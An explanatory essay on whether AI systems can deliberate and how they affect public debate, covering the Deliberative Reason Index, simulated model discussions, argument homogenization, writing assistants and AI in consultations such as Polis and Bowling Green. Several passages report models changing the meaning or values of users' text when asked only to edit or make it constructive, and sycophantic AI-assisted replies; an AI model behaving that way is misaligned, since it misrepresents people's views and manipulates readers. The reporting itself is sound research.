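Most political questions have no established correct answer, so researchers cannot test whether a group of models deliberates by checking its conclusion. The Discourse Quality Index instead scores how participants talk, but developers already train chatbots to be polite and give reasons, so a high score may not show that they deliberated. The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) compares how much group members agree on considerations with how much they agree on policies.

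*How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2024) describes the survey behind it. Before and after the discussion, participants respond to about 20 to 40 statements on the issue, such as "No development should be permitted in World Heritage areas", and rank a short list of policies. If the group has come to understand the issue in a common way, any two participants should agree about the policies about as much as they agree about the issue.

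The calculation compares participants in pairs. For each pair, the researcher works out how closely their responses to the statements agree, and then how closely their policy rankings agree. Both figures are Spearman correlations, which equal 1 when two people put everything in the same order and −1 when their orders are exactly opposite. The gap between the two figures shows how inconsistent the pair is. The formula is

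DRI = 1 − (2 ÷ number of pairs) × (sum of the gaps)

Suppose a parent, a teacher and a shopkeeper complete a survey about Mill Street:

| Pair | Agreement on considerations | Agreement on policies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and teacher | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Teacher and shopkeeper | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Parent and shopkeeper | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

The gaps add up to 0.5, so the DRI is 1 − (2/3)(0.5), or about 0.67. The parent and the shopkeeper disagree about both the considerations and the policies, but this barely lowers the score because the two disagreements are similar in size. Agreeing on a policy therefore does not by itself raise a group's score.

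The score can rise a great deal. Jurors in the citizens' jury on the Queensland rainforest road largely agreed at the start on the need to protect the forest and reef, but ranked the options for the road very differently. Niemeyer and colleagues blame this mismatch on misleading claims from both sides of the public debate. By the end, the jurors' rankings fitted their shared concerns, a strong majority wanted to close the road, and the DRI had risen from about zero to 0.49. The DRI rose in 16 of the 19 forums in the study.

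*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) prints the formula above and gives its range as −1 to 1, but small groups can score below −1. Two people who agree perfectly on the considerations but rank the policies in opposite orders have a gap of 2, which gives a score of −3. Five people who agree on every consideration but split three to two between opposite rankings score −1.4.

Niemeyer and Veri, who set out the original definition in 2022, plot each pair on a graph and measure the average distance from perfect consistency. They divide this by λ, the largest average they consider possible for a group of that size. In large groups, λ approaches 0.71 and the result matches Flechtner's formula. For three people they put λ at 0.47, which would lower the Mill Street score from 0.67 to 0.5. Their λ allows for a gap of only 1 per pair, so their version can also fall below −1 in small groups.

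The mistaken range has little practical effect because most observed scores are above zero, but the choice of formula can change a result. Kreia Umbelino and Veri's (2026) software package, *deliberr*, offers both an "original" and an "adjusted" calculation. Scores are comparable only if researchers use the same formula and, strictly speaking, the same survey.

### What happened when models debated

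Flechtner tested groups of five AI agents, giving each group one of 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had discussed, from climate policy to a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview and two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, some both with and without extended reasoning. Most groups were five copies of one model, but two configurations mixed models from different companies. Developers have since released stronger models, so the results apply to the leading models of late 2025.

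In two of the three conditions, each agent completed the DRI survey, spoke twice and completed the survey again. One of these conditions used a prompt that only told the agents to deliberate. The other used a longer prompt that asked them to give reasons, engage with other views and avoid premature consensus. In the third condition, the agents took the survey twice with no discussion in between. There were five runs for each combination of 11 configurations, 12 topics and three conditions, for a total of 1,980.

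| Measure | Groups of models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational quality, from 0 to 4 | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Gain in DRI | 0.029 | 0.099 |
| Diversity of survey answers at the start | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Change in diversity after discussion | +0.26 | −1.21 |

The conversational quality scores come from an automated version of the Discourse Quality Index, and the human figure comes from a European Deliberative Poll. Diversity is the average distance between two participants' survey answers. The models' DRI and diversity figures are for the longer prompt. The shorter prompt produced a smaller gain that Flechtner could not reliably distinguish from zero.

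The models therefore conversed about as well as people by this measure, but their discussions did little to bring preferences into line with considerations. The 95 per cent interval for their gain includes zero (−0.004 to 0.076), although a separate test detected an effect. The gain was largest for the Fremantle bridge, at about 0.24, and the score fell on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala. Flechtner concludes that models do better on practical questions than on disputes over values, but the results for single topics are too uncertain to establish this.

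People's advantage over the models, a gain about three times as large, is also uncertain. The interval for the human gain runs from 0.026 to 0.196 and overlaps the models' interval. The citizens had also heard from experts and had far longer discussions, whereas the agents exchanged ten messages in all. Niemeyer and colleagues found that information alone can raise the DRI somewhat, so part of the human advantage may come from hearing from the experts.

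Similar answers also leave the DRI less room to rise. Five agents that answered every question identically would score a perfect 1 before the discussion began. Flechtner measured diversity separately so that a group that started out alike would not get credit for reconciling different views.

Some of the lack of diversity comes from the design. Five copies of a model that receive the same prompt, with randomness set to zero, are likely to answer alike. The mixed groups are more informative because their models came from different companies, but their starting diversity was still only about 9.5, half the human figure. In the transcripts, agents tended to develop different parts of a position they already shared and rarely defended incompatible positions. Mercier and Sperber's theory suggests that this is a weakness because disagreement gives a group a reason to look for flaws.

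### Assigning the agents different views

In a pilot with 60 discussions, two models and three topics, Flechtner tried to increase disagreement among the agents by giving them different views. Flechtner sorted real assembly members into five clusters by their views, and a model described the outlook of each cluster. Each agent in a group received a different description. Starting diversity rose from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human level, but the DRI did not improve. Its estimated change was −0.058, which is compatible with no effect.

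The agents converged on the considerations but not on the policies. In the human assemblies on the same topics, people converged on both, and more on the policies than on the considerations. Flechtner infers that people adjust their preferences to fit the considerations they share, while models tend to do the reverse.

A simpler explanation is that the prompt instructed each agent to adopt its assigned viewpoint "consistently" in both the survey and the discussion, so an agent that changed its policy ranking could have been disobeying. The descriptions also concentrated on the five opinions that most distinguished each cluster, and two of the 15 clusters contained only one person, which probably made the agents more extreme than a typical assembly. A fairer trial would give agents a starting view and explicitly allow them to abandon it. The pilot shows that assigning different opinions is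 not enough, but it leaves open whether another prompt would work.

### Comparing single models with people

Gustavo Kreia Umbelino and Francesco Veri (2025) gave the DRI survey to 54 language models individually and compared their answers with those of 526 participants in 24 deliberations. According to Flechtner's summary, the models scored 0.18 on average and the human participants scored 0.34. The participants scored higher in 19 of the 24 cases. They consistently outperformed 23 of the models, while the other 31 did about as well as the participants on average. Larger and newer models were not reliably better, and models with extended reasoning had no clear advantage.

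An individual's DRI depends on how well their answers fit those of the rest of the group. A model with coherent answers can therefore still score poorly against a particular assembly if those answers reflect a different view of the issue from the citizens'. The citizens had also finished deliberating, while the models had received no transcript of the discussion. The comparison shows that many models are poor substitutes for the members of a particular assembly, which is evidence against using digital stand-ins. It is weaker evidence about whether a model could learn from the assembly's discussion.

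The two tests also do not provide independent confirmation, because Flechtner, Kreia Umbelino and Veri all work at the Centre for Democracy Studies (ZDA) in Aarau, Switzerland, and Veri helped to devise the DRI. The centre describes its research on the question in *Triage against the Machine*. The 1,980 runs appear in several publications, including Flechtner's *Procedural Parity, Outcome Mismatch* (2026) and *Can LLMs deliberate?*, which introduces the simulation software. Other teams would need to repeat the work, preferably with other measures.

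### Whether the survey means the same thing for a model

Flechtner holds that a system deliberates only if it shows conversational quality, a gain in DRI and diversity. This rule would be too strict if applied to single groups of people. Three of the 19 human forums showed no rise in DRI, and a village whose residents already agreed would fail on diversity. The rule also depends on the survey measuring the same thing in models as in people.

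People usually hold some opinions before and after a survey, but a model generates its ratings in response to a prompt, and a different prompt may produce different ratings. Gudiño and colleagues presented each pair of proposals in both orders during training, because the order of the text can bias a model's answers. After the discussion, Flechtner gave the agents the transcript and their earlier answers and instructed them to update those answers. Some of the changes may reflect that instruction rather than the arguments, though comparison with the survey-only runs should remove part of this effect.

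Flechtner acknowledges that the DRI measures only the pattern that reasoning should produce, and that a model might reproduce this pattern without weighing anything. People could in principle do the same, but researchers can also ask them why they changed their minds, and Niemeyer and Veri recommend interpreting scores with close knowledge of the group. A model's explanation of its own ratings is more generated text and may not describe how it arrived at them. The *deliberr* package also includes the human answers from 24 deliberations, and newer models may have trained on them, which would complicate future tests.

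Some checks are easier to run on models than on people. Researchers could reword the statements and see whether an agent's ratings stay the same, or test whether its ratings predict what it argues for in the discussion. They could also give the agent the same transcript with one argument removed, which is impossible with a person who has already heard it. If the agent's policy ranking changed when the transcript included a relevant argument, but not when that argument was removed or replaced by an irrelevant one of the same length, that would be better evidence that reasons caused the change.

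## Whether AI-written text narrows the range of arguments

The AI agents in Flechtner's simulations started with far more similar opinions than the members of citizens' assemblies. Such uniformity could also affect debates among people, many of whom now write with a language model's help. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, argue that language models are standardizing how people write and reason. Models learn the most frequent patterns in their training text, so they reproduce common views and underrepresent rare ones. Later training on people's ratings reduces the variety further. Hundreds of millions of people get text from the same few models and repeat some of it in their own writing, which developers may then use to train new models. Researchers call the result homogenization, a narrowing of the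 range of arguments, values or styles in a body of text or a group of people.

Evidence that models write alike does not prove that their users do, or that public debate has narrowed. Suppose five residents each ask a different chatbot whether the town should close Mill Street, and every chatbot recommends a one-month trial. The residents may ignore the suggestion and post what they already thought. Even if they all post in favour of a trial, the debate loses an argument only if one of them would otherwise have made a point that nobody else makes.

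### How similar the models' arguments are

The most detailed comparison comes from Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*. They collected 1,039 short essays from 195 debates in Room for Debate, a *New York Times* feature that ran until 2018 and in which several writers answered the same question. They added 448 longer replies from 61 forums in the magazine *Boston Review*. Five models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and MiniMax, then wrote 23,381 essays on the same questions.

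Another Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, extracted each essay's main argument (the overall claim it defends) and its sub-arguments (the separate reasons and evidence for that claim). It then compared pairs of arguments from the same debate and labelled each pair equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. Kim and colleagues counted equivalent and strongly overlapping pairs as matches. Two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs themselves, and the model's labels agreed with each researcher's on whether a pair matched 93 per cent of the time.

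An argument is unique if it matches no other argument in its group. Small groups look more varied than large ones because they contain fewer possible matches, so the researchers calculated the rate for samples of equal size. Take an argument that matches d others in a group of n. If a random sample of m arguments includes it, the probability that the sample includes none of its matches is

C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) ÷ C(n − 1, m − 1)

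where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The unique rate is the average of this probability across the group. Suppose two of five residents make the same argument about Mill Street and the other three each make a different one. Among all five, the unique rate is 60 per cent. In a sample of three, each of the matching arguments has a 50 per cent chance of appearing without the other, so the rate rises to 80 per cent.

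When the models received only the question, 3.4 per cent of their main arguments were unique within a *New York Times* debate, compared with 65.3 per cent of the human writers'. In *Boston Review* the figures were 18.4 and 78.6 per cent. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping up basic hygiene but not pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers said much the same, while others discussed religious purification or how ideas of cleanliness differ between cultures. Of the models' arguments, 77 per cent matched something a human writer had said in the same debate. On questions with two clear sides, 63 per cent of the models' essays took a strong position, compared with 76 per cent of the human essays.

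The counting method probably widened the gap. The human figure includes every writer, but the model figure includes only one representative argument from each model. Each model wrote several essays per question, so this leaves out its less typical answers.

The human writers were not typical of the public either. Editors had invited or commissioned them, and an editor planning a debate has good reason to choose people who disagree and know about different things. Five residents picked at random would probably repeat one another more. The result shows that five chatbots are a poor substitute for an editor's panel, but it may exaggerate how much chatbots differ from ordinary people. Flechtner's comparison suggests some difference would remain, because citizens' assemblies choose their members largely by lot.

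Editors' preference for disagreement explains less of the difference in sub-arguments. In 16 debates, at least three human writers and all five models defended the same main argument. In these essays, 41.0 per cent of the human sub-arguments were unique, compared with 9.1 per cent of the models'. Human writers more often relied on specific cases or measures, such as Hurricane Sandy or cycle lanes physically separated from traffic. The models more often gave general reasons, such as that the damage from a security breach extends beyond the company to the public. Giving a model a human writer's main argument, tone and anonymized biography increased this variety only somewhat. When the same model wrote on behalf of different writers in this way, 18.4 per cent of its sub-arguments were unique.

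### Asking for more variety

The researchers also told each model to write a set of essays at once and make them as different as possible. This worked well by one measure, the unique rate for main arguments, which rose to between 45 per cent for GPT and 82 per cent for Gemini, above the human rate.

But each model's set covered only 50 to 55 per cent of the distinct arguments that human writers had made. The five sets together covered 74 per cent. They included 98 per cent of the arguments that several human writers shared, but 68 per cent of those that only one writer made. Many of the models' additional arguments were ones that no human writer had made, such as the idea that an obsession with sterility isolates people from one another.

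These coverage figures should be compared with a human benchmark. A second panel of nine writers would also miss many of the first panel's arguments, since many of those were each made by only one writer. An argument is also no worse because none of the invited writers thought of it. In the experiments where a bot asked groups whether they had considered various points, arguments from outside the group broadened the discussion. A resident who asks a chatbot for ten different objections to closing Mill Street may well find one that the town has overlooked, but most people who want help with a post ask for only one version.

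Training may partly explain the models' uniformity. Kim and colleagues tested six automated evaluators, including two reward models, which developers use to steer a chatbot towards answers that people like. All six tended to rate essays with common arguments above essays with unique ones, and most rated a model's essay above a human one with the same main argument. The study did not measure whether the common arguments deserved the higher ratings, though an evaluator that scored argument quality also rated them higher in about 62 per cent of debates.

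### Newer models and web search

Models have become more varied in the facts they mention. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests for information about each of 155 topics. They split the answers into some 70 million claims and grouped claims with the same meaning. They measured variety with Hill-Shannon diversity, an index from ecology defined as exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is each claim's share of the total. The score is the number of equally common claims that would produce the same variety. Four equally common claims score 4, but four claims score only about 1.2 if one makes up 97 per cent of the total and the others 1 per cent each.

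Newer models generally scored higher for variety than older ones in every family except Alibaba's Qwen. GPT-5, the most varied model, averaged 2,621. The top 40 Google results for the same topics averaged 3,110, which is 18.7 per cent higher. Models that used search results were more varied than those that did not, and small models were more varied than large ones. For topics tied to particular countries, the models' claims often matched the English Wikipedia better than the local-language edition.

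These findings are compatible with argument collapse, because a model's answers can contain more facts and still support the same conclusion each time. False claims also raise the index as much as true ones. The comparison with search assumes that people read many pages, which few do before posting on a forum.

The models resemble one another in values as well as in arguments. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that the models' value profiles were narrower and more uniform than those of any human population.

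### What models do to people's writing

People can reject or edit what a model suggests, so they don't necessarily adopt its habits. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly selected 55 participants to have access to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and let them use it as they liked. About half of the 55 let the model write much of the essay. The rest ignored it or used it mainly for information and advice.

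The share of neutral essays was 69 per cent higher among heavy users than among people without access. Heavy users also thought their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were just as satisfied with them. Light users' essays resembled those of people without access. But participants chose how heavily to use the model, so despite the random assignment, heavy users may have differed from the others from the start. Someone with no firm opinion about money and happiness, for example, might be willing to let the model do the work but might also have written a neutral essay without it.

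Abdulhai and colleagues avoided this problem in a second test, which used 86 student essays about self-driving cars written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each draft and the student had then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They used embeddings to compare the texts' meanings, as the designers of the Habermas Machine had done. The students' small revisions moved the essays in different directions, while the models' larger revisions moved them in the same direction, towards a region of the embedding space that contained no human essay.

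This happened even when the models were told to correct only the grammar. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". The corrected version said that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which is closer to the opposite. The models also cut pronouns by about half in general revisions, and replaced personal experience with statistics and logic. A resident's story about a car nearly hitting her son could become a paragraph on pedestrian safety. Young and Sanders wanted deliberation to make room for such personal accounts.

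The students never saw these edits and might have rejected many of them, so the test does not show what they would have submitted. But a writer in a hurry could easily miss an edit that reversed a comparison.

### When "constructive" changes the message

Some platforms are adding language models to encourage civil discussion. Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha tested how this could affect the values in comments in *LLMs Homogenize Values in Constructive Arguments on Value-Laden Topics* (2025). Their experiments involved 465 people from India and the United States. Participants commented on hostile Reddit threads about same-sex marriage or Islam, and GPT-4 rewrote their comments to make them more constructive. The researchers compared the values in 218 pairs of comments, using psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of basic human values.

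The rewritten comments put less weight on conservative values, such as tradition, security and conformity, and more on concern for other people and for society. Rewriting also often changed the position a comment expressed. One Indian participant objected that same-sex marriage would affect the country's heritage and culture, but the rewritten comment said that legalization "wouldn't necessarily impact India's culture or heritage". When other people read both versions, opponents of same-sex marriage or Islam found the human comments closer to their own values, and supporters preferred the rewritten ones.

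Some of the original comments may have been uncivil by Papacharissi's definition, and a forum could have grounds to reject them. When a moderator rejects a comment, the writer knows and can object. But if a tool rewrites it, readers may take the new version for the writer's sincere opinion. The assistant in Argyle's chats about gun laws let writers refuse its suggestions, and a civility tool needs at least that safeguard to help people disagree without hiding the disagreement.

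Shahid and colleagues tested one model, now several generations old, on two subjects where developers have strong reasons to prevent offensive output. A model might change the values expressed in a comment less if the comment were about local parking.

### Writing assistants that shift opinions

Writing with a model can also change what people think. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some of them used an assistant set up to suggest either positive or negative text. They were more likely to argue the side the assistant suggested, and their answers to a later survey shifted the same way. In later experiments, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found similar shifts on issues such as the death penalty, even when they warned people that the assistant was biased.

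People may be less guarded with a writing assistant than with a chatbot that openly argues with them, because its suggestions appear as continuations of their own sentences. They may also come to believe a position because they have written it down, as the tournament debaters came to believe the side they had prepared to argue.

Assistants that shift their users' opinions make those opinions more alike only if the assistants lean the same way. If half the town used an assistant biased towards closing Mill Street and the other half used one biased against it, opinions would move further apart. The essays that Kim and colleagues collected suggest that leading models often lean the same way when given only a question. But the assistants in the opinion experiments were instructed to favour one side, so those experiments do not show how far an ordinary chatbot would shift its users' opinions.

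### Whether public debate has become narrower

People's writing can become more alike without the public losing any arguments. Suppose 100 residents post about Mill Street, and 20 of them use a chatbot that gives them all the same argument. If those 20 would otherwise have repeated points that the other 80 make, no argument is lost. If they would otherwise have stayed silent, the debate gains 20 participants. But the town loses an argument if one of the 20 would have been the only person to mention the disabled residents who cannot walk from the car park. In the newspaper debates, models also most often missed arguments that only one person made.

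Measuring such a loss requires comparing a whole forum with what it would have been like without AI. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, attempted a similar comparison for r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum, using 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 users. To estimate the effect of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, they measured how comments changed between the three months before that date and the three months after it. They then subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier to remove seasonal patterns.

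Wang and colleagues scored each comment's political slant from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by comparing its phrases with those used by Democrats and Republicans in Congress in 2021. "Gun violence", for example, counts as liberal and "illegal immigrants" as conservative. After the release, comments by liberal-leaning users became about 0.003 more liberal, and those by conservative-leaning users became more conservative by the same amount. Because most comments score close to zero, they equate this shift with moving a typical comment into the most extreme 30 per cent on its side. Hostility and toxicity fell slightly, but scores for anger, fear, sadness and surprise did not noticeably change.

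### How the Reddit study infers AI's role

Nobody knows which of these comments came from ChatGPT, so the researchers relied on indirect signs. They looked at how long each comment was, how many passive verbs it had and how predictable its wording was to GPT-2, an older language model. They also used a detector that OpenAI released in 2019, which estimates the probability that a person wrote a text. They classed the 30 per cent of comments with the lowest probabilities as AI-assisted.

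After ChatGPT's release, comments by less active users became longer and more predictable, and the increase in polarization was concentrated among these users. Comments classed as AI-assisted tended to move towards the slant of whatever they replied to. Wang and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with the text a user gives them. Most replies on political forums go to people on the same side, where agreement would reinforce existing views, though it would moderate them in replies to opponents.

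The detector is a weak basis for this explanation. It gave the average comment in the sample a 28.6 per cent probability of being human-written, although nine of the twelve months in the sample came before ChatGPT's release. The slant score is also weak evidence because it measures vocabulary rather than agreement. A user who repeats "illegal immigrants" to criticise the phrase would appear to move towards the opponent's position.

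The polarization result may also come partly from how the researchers classified users. They labelled people liberal-leaning or conservative-leaning by their comments from June to November 2021, and the last three of those months were also the "before" period in the comparison year. If a user with few political views happened to write "gun violence" that autumn, the researchers would label the user liberal-leaning, and the user's average score would drift back towards zero over the winter. There would be no such drift the following year, because the labels do not depend on comments from autumn 2022. Subtracting the first year's drift would then make the user appear to have become more liberal after ChatGPT's release. Conservative-leaning users would appear to have become more conservative for the same reason. The drift would be largest for people who post rarely, the group in which the study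 found the most polarization.

Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with earlier dates, including the midterm elections that November, and did not find the same polarization. This makes the elections or a long-term trend less likely explanations, but it does not clearly rule out the drift. The fall in hostility does not have this problem, because the researchers did not label users by how hostile they were. But hostility might have fallen partly because the election campaign ended, and there was no comparable campaign the year before.

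Even a real increase in polarization would not show that the range of arguments had narrowed, since two hostile camps can make as many different arguments as a group of moderates. But if replies increasingly repeat the views in the posts above them, fewer people in each thread will read an objection.

### Signs of narrowing elsewhere

Some evidence comes from peer review, a form of written debate outside politics. Reviewers for the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference, recommend which research papers it should accept. Detection software classed 21 per cent of the reviews for its 2026 meeting as AI-written, although the conference forbade this. Abdulhai and colleagues compared about 9,000 AI-written reviews with human reviews of the same papers. The AI reviews gave slightly higher scores on average (4.43 compared with 4.13) and commented less on clarity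 and relevance and more on reproducibility and scalability. If reviewers keep using AI to write their reviews, a field's criteria for judging research could change without anyone having argued for the change. But the comparison does not show that the conference accepted a narrower range of papers.

In an earlier version of their article, Sourati and colleagues also cite findings that style is becoming less varied on Reddit and in scientific writing. This is evidence about wording more than about reasons, because people can express very different arguments in a similar style. A loss of variety could still reinforce itself. Wright and colleagues warn that if AI-written pages come to dominate search results, those results will stop making chatbots' answers more varied.

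### The case for help and for shared standards

Someone who finds writing difficult may not post at all without AI help. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) found that ideas from GPT-4 improved people's short stories, especially those of less creative writers, but also made the stories more similar to one another. Better writing may not justify that loss of originality in fiction, but in a debate about Mill Street, a clear post from a resident who has never dared to write one could justify some of it. Such posts would also partly address Young's and Sanders's complaint about whom deliberation favours.

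Such help carries a risk for the people who need it most. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a survey in which young people who enjoyed writing tended to add their own thinking to a model's text, while those who struggled with writing were more likely to use it unchanged. In an experiment by Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues (2025), AI suggestions also made Indian participants write more like Americans. A newcomer's post written with AI help might therefore attract more readers but convey less of what the newcomer could have told them.

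Sourati and colleagues worry about homogenization but accept that some standardization is useful. Too much variety makes it harder to communicate and coordinate, and a standard language can protect people from prejudice against their dialect. Standard wording can also hide clues to a writer's identity from anyone who wants to monitor or discriminate against them. On a town forum, for example, it helps if residents use the same name for a proposal and the same traffic count. Dryzek and Niemeyer's meta-consensus is also a form of standardization, because it requires opponents to accept a common list of considerations.

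A high unique rate is therefore not in itself a sign of good deliberation. The essays in Room for Debate may have been so varied partly because each writer made a separate point and did not have to answer the others. In a good discussion, people drop some arguments that have been refuted and repeat others they find convincing. Convergence is more worrying if it happens because people asked similar chatbots before they talked to one another. The group may then never hear the objections that, according to Mercier and Sperber's theory, make reasoning together better than reasoning alone.

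## AI in public consultations and citizens' willingness to take part

France's Grand Débat, a national consultation in 2019, drew 1.9 million submissions through its website. In Britain, 25 analysts need three months to work through a consultation with 30,000 responses. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) gives these figures in *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*. Governments increasingly use AI to read responses to consultations. The software affects which arguments officials see, so it can narrow a debate even if no resident used a chatbot to write.

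### How Polis works

The best-known tool for large consultations, Polis, is older than today's language models. Participants see short statements by other participants, one at a time, and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can add their own statements but cannot reply to anyone else's. When Taiwan used Polis in 2015 to discuss the ride-hailing company Uber, vTaiwan's instructions on *UberX 自用車載客* were to begin each statement with "I feel", limit it to a single feeling and not ask questions.

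The software arranges the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It then looks for the main patterns in how people's votes differ and groups people who voted alike, without data on anyone's age, income or party. Most of the table is empty because hardly anyone votes on every statement, so a person's place on the map is partly a guess.

Polis can rank statements by their support across groups as well as by their total support. For each group, it adds 1 to the number who agreed and 2 to the number who voted, then divides the first figure by the second. The additions stop a statement with only two votes from getting a perfect score. Multiplying the results for all the groups gives the statement's score. Suppose 100 people vote on Mill Street and the software finds two groups:

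| Statement | Group of 80, mostly for closing | Group of 20, mostly against | Total support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the street all day | 76 agree | 2 agree | 78% | 0.13 |
| Let delivery vans in before eight | 52 agree | 16 agree | 68% | 0.50 |

The statement about vans scores higher, though fewer people support it, because low support in either group lowers the product. The majority therefore cannot win by numbers alone. vTaiwan likewise told participants in its instructions that the system was not a head count.

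Polis protects a minority only if its members vote alike often enough to form a group. The disabled residents who cannot walk from the car park may agree with their neighbours about everything except the closure, and the software would then spread them across the other groups. A statement can also score well because it is vague. Participants don't have to answer objections, so Polis mostly finds agreement that already exists.

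*AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) describes language models that summarise how different opinion groups voted, and notes that a model able to take in more text at once can write a more nuanced summary. Language models can also sort statements by topic and translate them.

### What became of Taiwan's Uber consultation

Volunteer programmers and government officials ran vTaiwan together. One of its first large discussions was about UberX, which let drivers without a taxi licence carry passengers in their own cars. After the online vote, Uber, its critics and officials met on 27 August 2015. In a transcript on archive.tw (2015), Mu-Heng Wang of the transport ministry said he had come to listen as well as to state the official view. One of the most popular statements in the online vote, with about 95 per cent support, was that the government should make the taxi industry match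 the quality of Uber's service.

In 2016 the ministry created a new class of app-booked taxis that do not have to be yellow, which fitted that statement well. But the dispute with Uber continued. By December 2016 the company had been fined NT$66 million for 465 violations, and the cabinet planned to raise the maximum fine from NT$150,000 to NT$25 million, according to Fortune (2016). Uber complained that the government had made the decision "without consultation".

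In 2017 Uber resumed its service by working with car rental companies. In 2019 the ministry proposed that rental cars with drivers should charge by the hour or day and return to their garage after each trip. In *Service Continues*, Uber says the ministry left drivers, rental companies and consumers out of its consultation on the change. About 5,000 drivers protested in Taipei that April, and an opinion article in the Taipei Times (2019) accused the ministry of protecting taxi fleets. Enforcement began on 1 December (Taipei Times, 2019).

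The 2015 discussion therefore influenced one set of rules, but did not bind the ministry when it wrote the next. vTaiwan's organisers have said that 80 per cent of the 26 issues it had discussed by 2018 led to decisive government action. The Uber discussion would count as a success by that measure, but the measure does not show how closely the government followed the statements people agreed on, or whether it would have acted anyway.

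### Fifty cases and a handful of tests

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (OECD and Bertelsmann Stiftung, 2026) surveys 50 uses of AI in 22 countries and sorts them into nine types. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, co-financed the work. The three most common types are "sense-making" (sorting and summarising what people write), chatbots that answer questions about a consultation, and automatic translation. Local governments lead in using AI this way, mostly through pilots and one-off projects. The OECD found the cases through desk research and warns that they may not represent AI use in general.

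Translation can change who is able to join a discussion. Participants in the Conference on the Future of Europe could write in any of the European Union's 24 official languages, and software translated their contributions. California's online consultation after the 2025 Los Angeles fires offered information in eight languages but did not translate people's comments. In *Democracy in Practice* (2026), Carolyn Lukensmeyer writes that this severely limited discussion between speakers of different languages.

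The OECD's chapter on AI in public consultations reports tests or estimates for only a few uses. In Cambridge, England, council staff estimated that AI halved the time they needed to analyse comments on a design guide for the city's northern neighbourhoods. In a 2021 experiment on Madrid's participation website, software suggested proposals that matched people's interests, grouped people with similar interests and summarised comments. Users felt less overloaded and interacted more, but the summaries needed further work.

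The British government tested its AI tool, Consult, on responses to a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Consult identified themes well enough to speed up the analysts' work and helped reduce reviewer bias. But it was poor at detecting themes that were missing from its list, and analysts wanted more control over some steps. The government estimates that using it for every consultation would save 75,000 hours and £20 million a year. That is over £260 an hour, so the estimate probably includes more than analysts' pay.

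These tests measured speed and convenience, not whether consultations led to better decisions. The difference matters because many people doubt that governments listen. In the OECD's 2023 survey on trust, fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt the opinion expressed in a public consultation. A ministry can ignore a summary however quickly it is produced, and the OECD accepts that AI cannot repair this disconnect between consultations and decisions.

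### Following a comment through Bowling Green

One of the largest documented cases comes from Warren County, Kentucky, whose main city is Bowling Green. The county has about 150,000 residents and expects 233,000 by 2050. About 2,000 people there had already used Polis in 2018, according to The Computational Democracy Project's *Townhall meeting in Kentucky turns tables on polarization*. For 33 days in early 2025, a local strategy firm, Innovation Engine, used Polis to ask what people wanted the area to become. Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds technology for public debate, then applied its Sensemaker software, which runs on Google's Gemini models.

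Polygraph's public report, *We Asked. You answered*, records 7,890 participants and 1,034,868 votes on 3,940 ideas. The average participant therefore voted on 131 ideas, about 3 per cent of the total, and the average idea received 263 votes.

Suppose a parent submitted the statement "Give every school a quiet room for autistic pupils" to Polis. A few hundred other residents would vote on it, and Sensemaker would then assign it to a topic. According to Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation*, repeated runs put a comment under the same topic about 90 per cent of the time, though the documentation describes the software in general and not its settings for Bowling Green. In Bowling Green, the special education category had 5 ideas and the general schools category had 153, so the parent's idea would be much easier to overlook in the larger one.

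For each category, the software describes up to five themes. It uses only what people wrote, not how others voted, so a popular idea has no advantage over an unpopular one at this stage. A separate step uses only the votes to list the statements with the clearest agreement and those with the clearest disagreement, excluding any with fewer than 20 votes. If most people passed on the quiet room because they knew no autistic children, it would probably appear on neither list. The documented calculation also uses vote totals, so a statement that wins support from opposing groups can lose the advantage that Polis's own ranking would give it.

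The real report's summary of education ends by mentioning "vocational training and special education needs", and those last three words are its only reference to the special education ideas. The organisers also published the full data, so a reader could still find the parent's sentence, but would have to look for it.

People then condensed the results further. Around 100 local leaders, volunteering in eight groups, combined the public's ideas with their own, and Innovation Engine merged the groups' reports. BG2050 Initiative's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) presented nine priorities to the county's governing body on 30 April 2026. The one on education calls for "academic approaches that are tailored to each learner's individual needs", which is broad enough to cover a quiet room or almost anything else a school might do. Nobody would have asked the county to carry out the parent's idea, even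 though nobody had rejected it.

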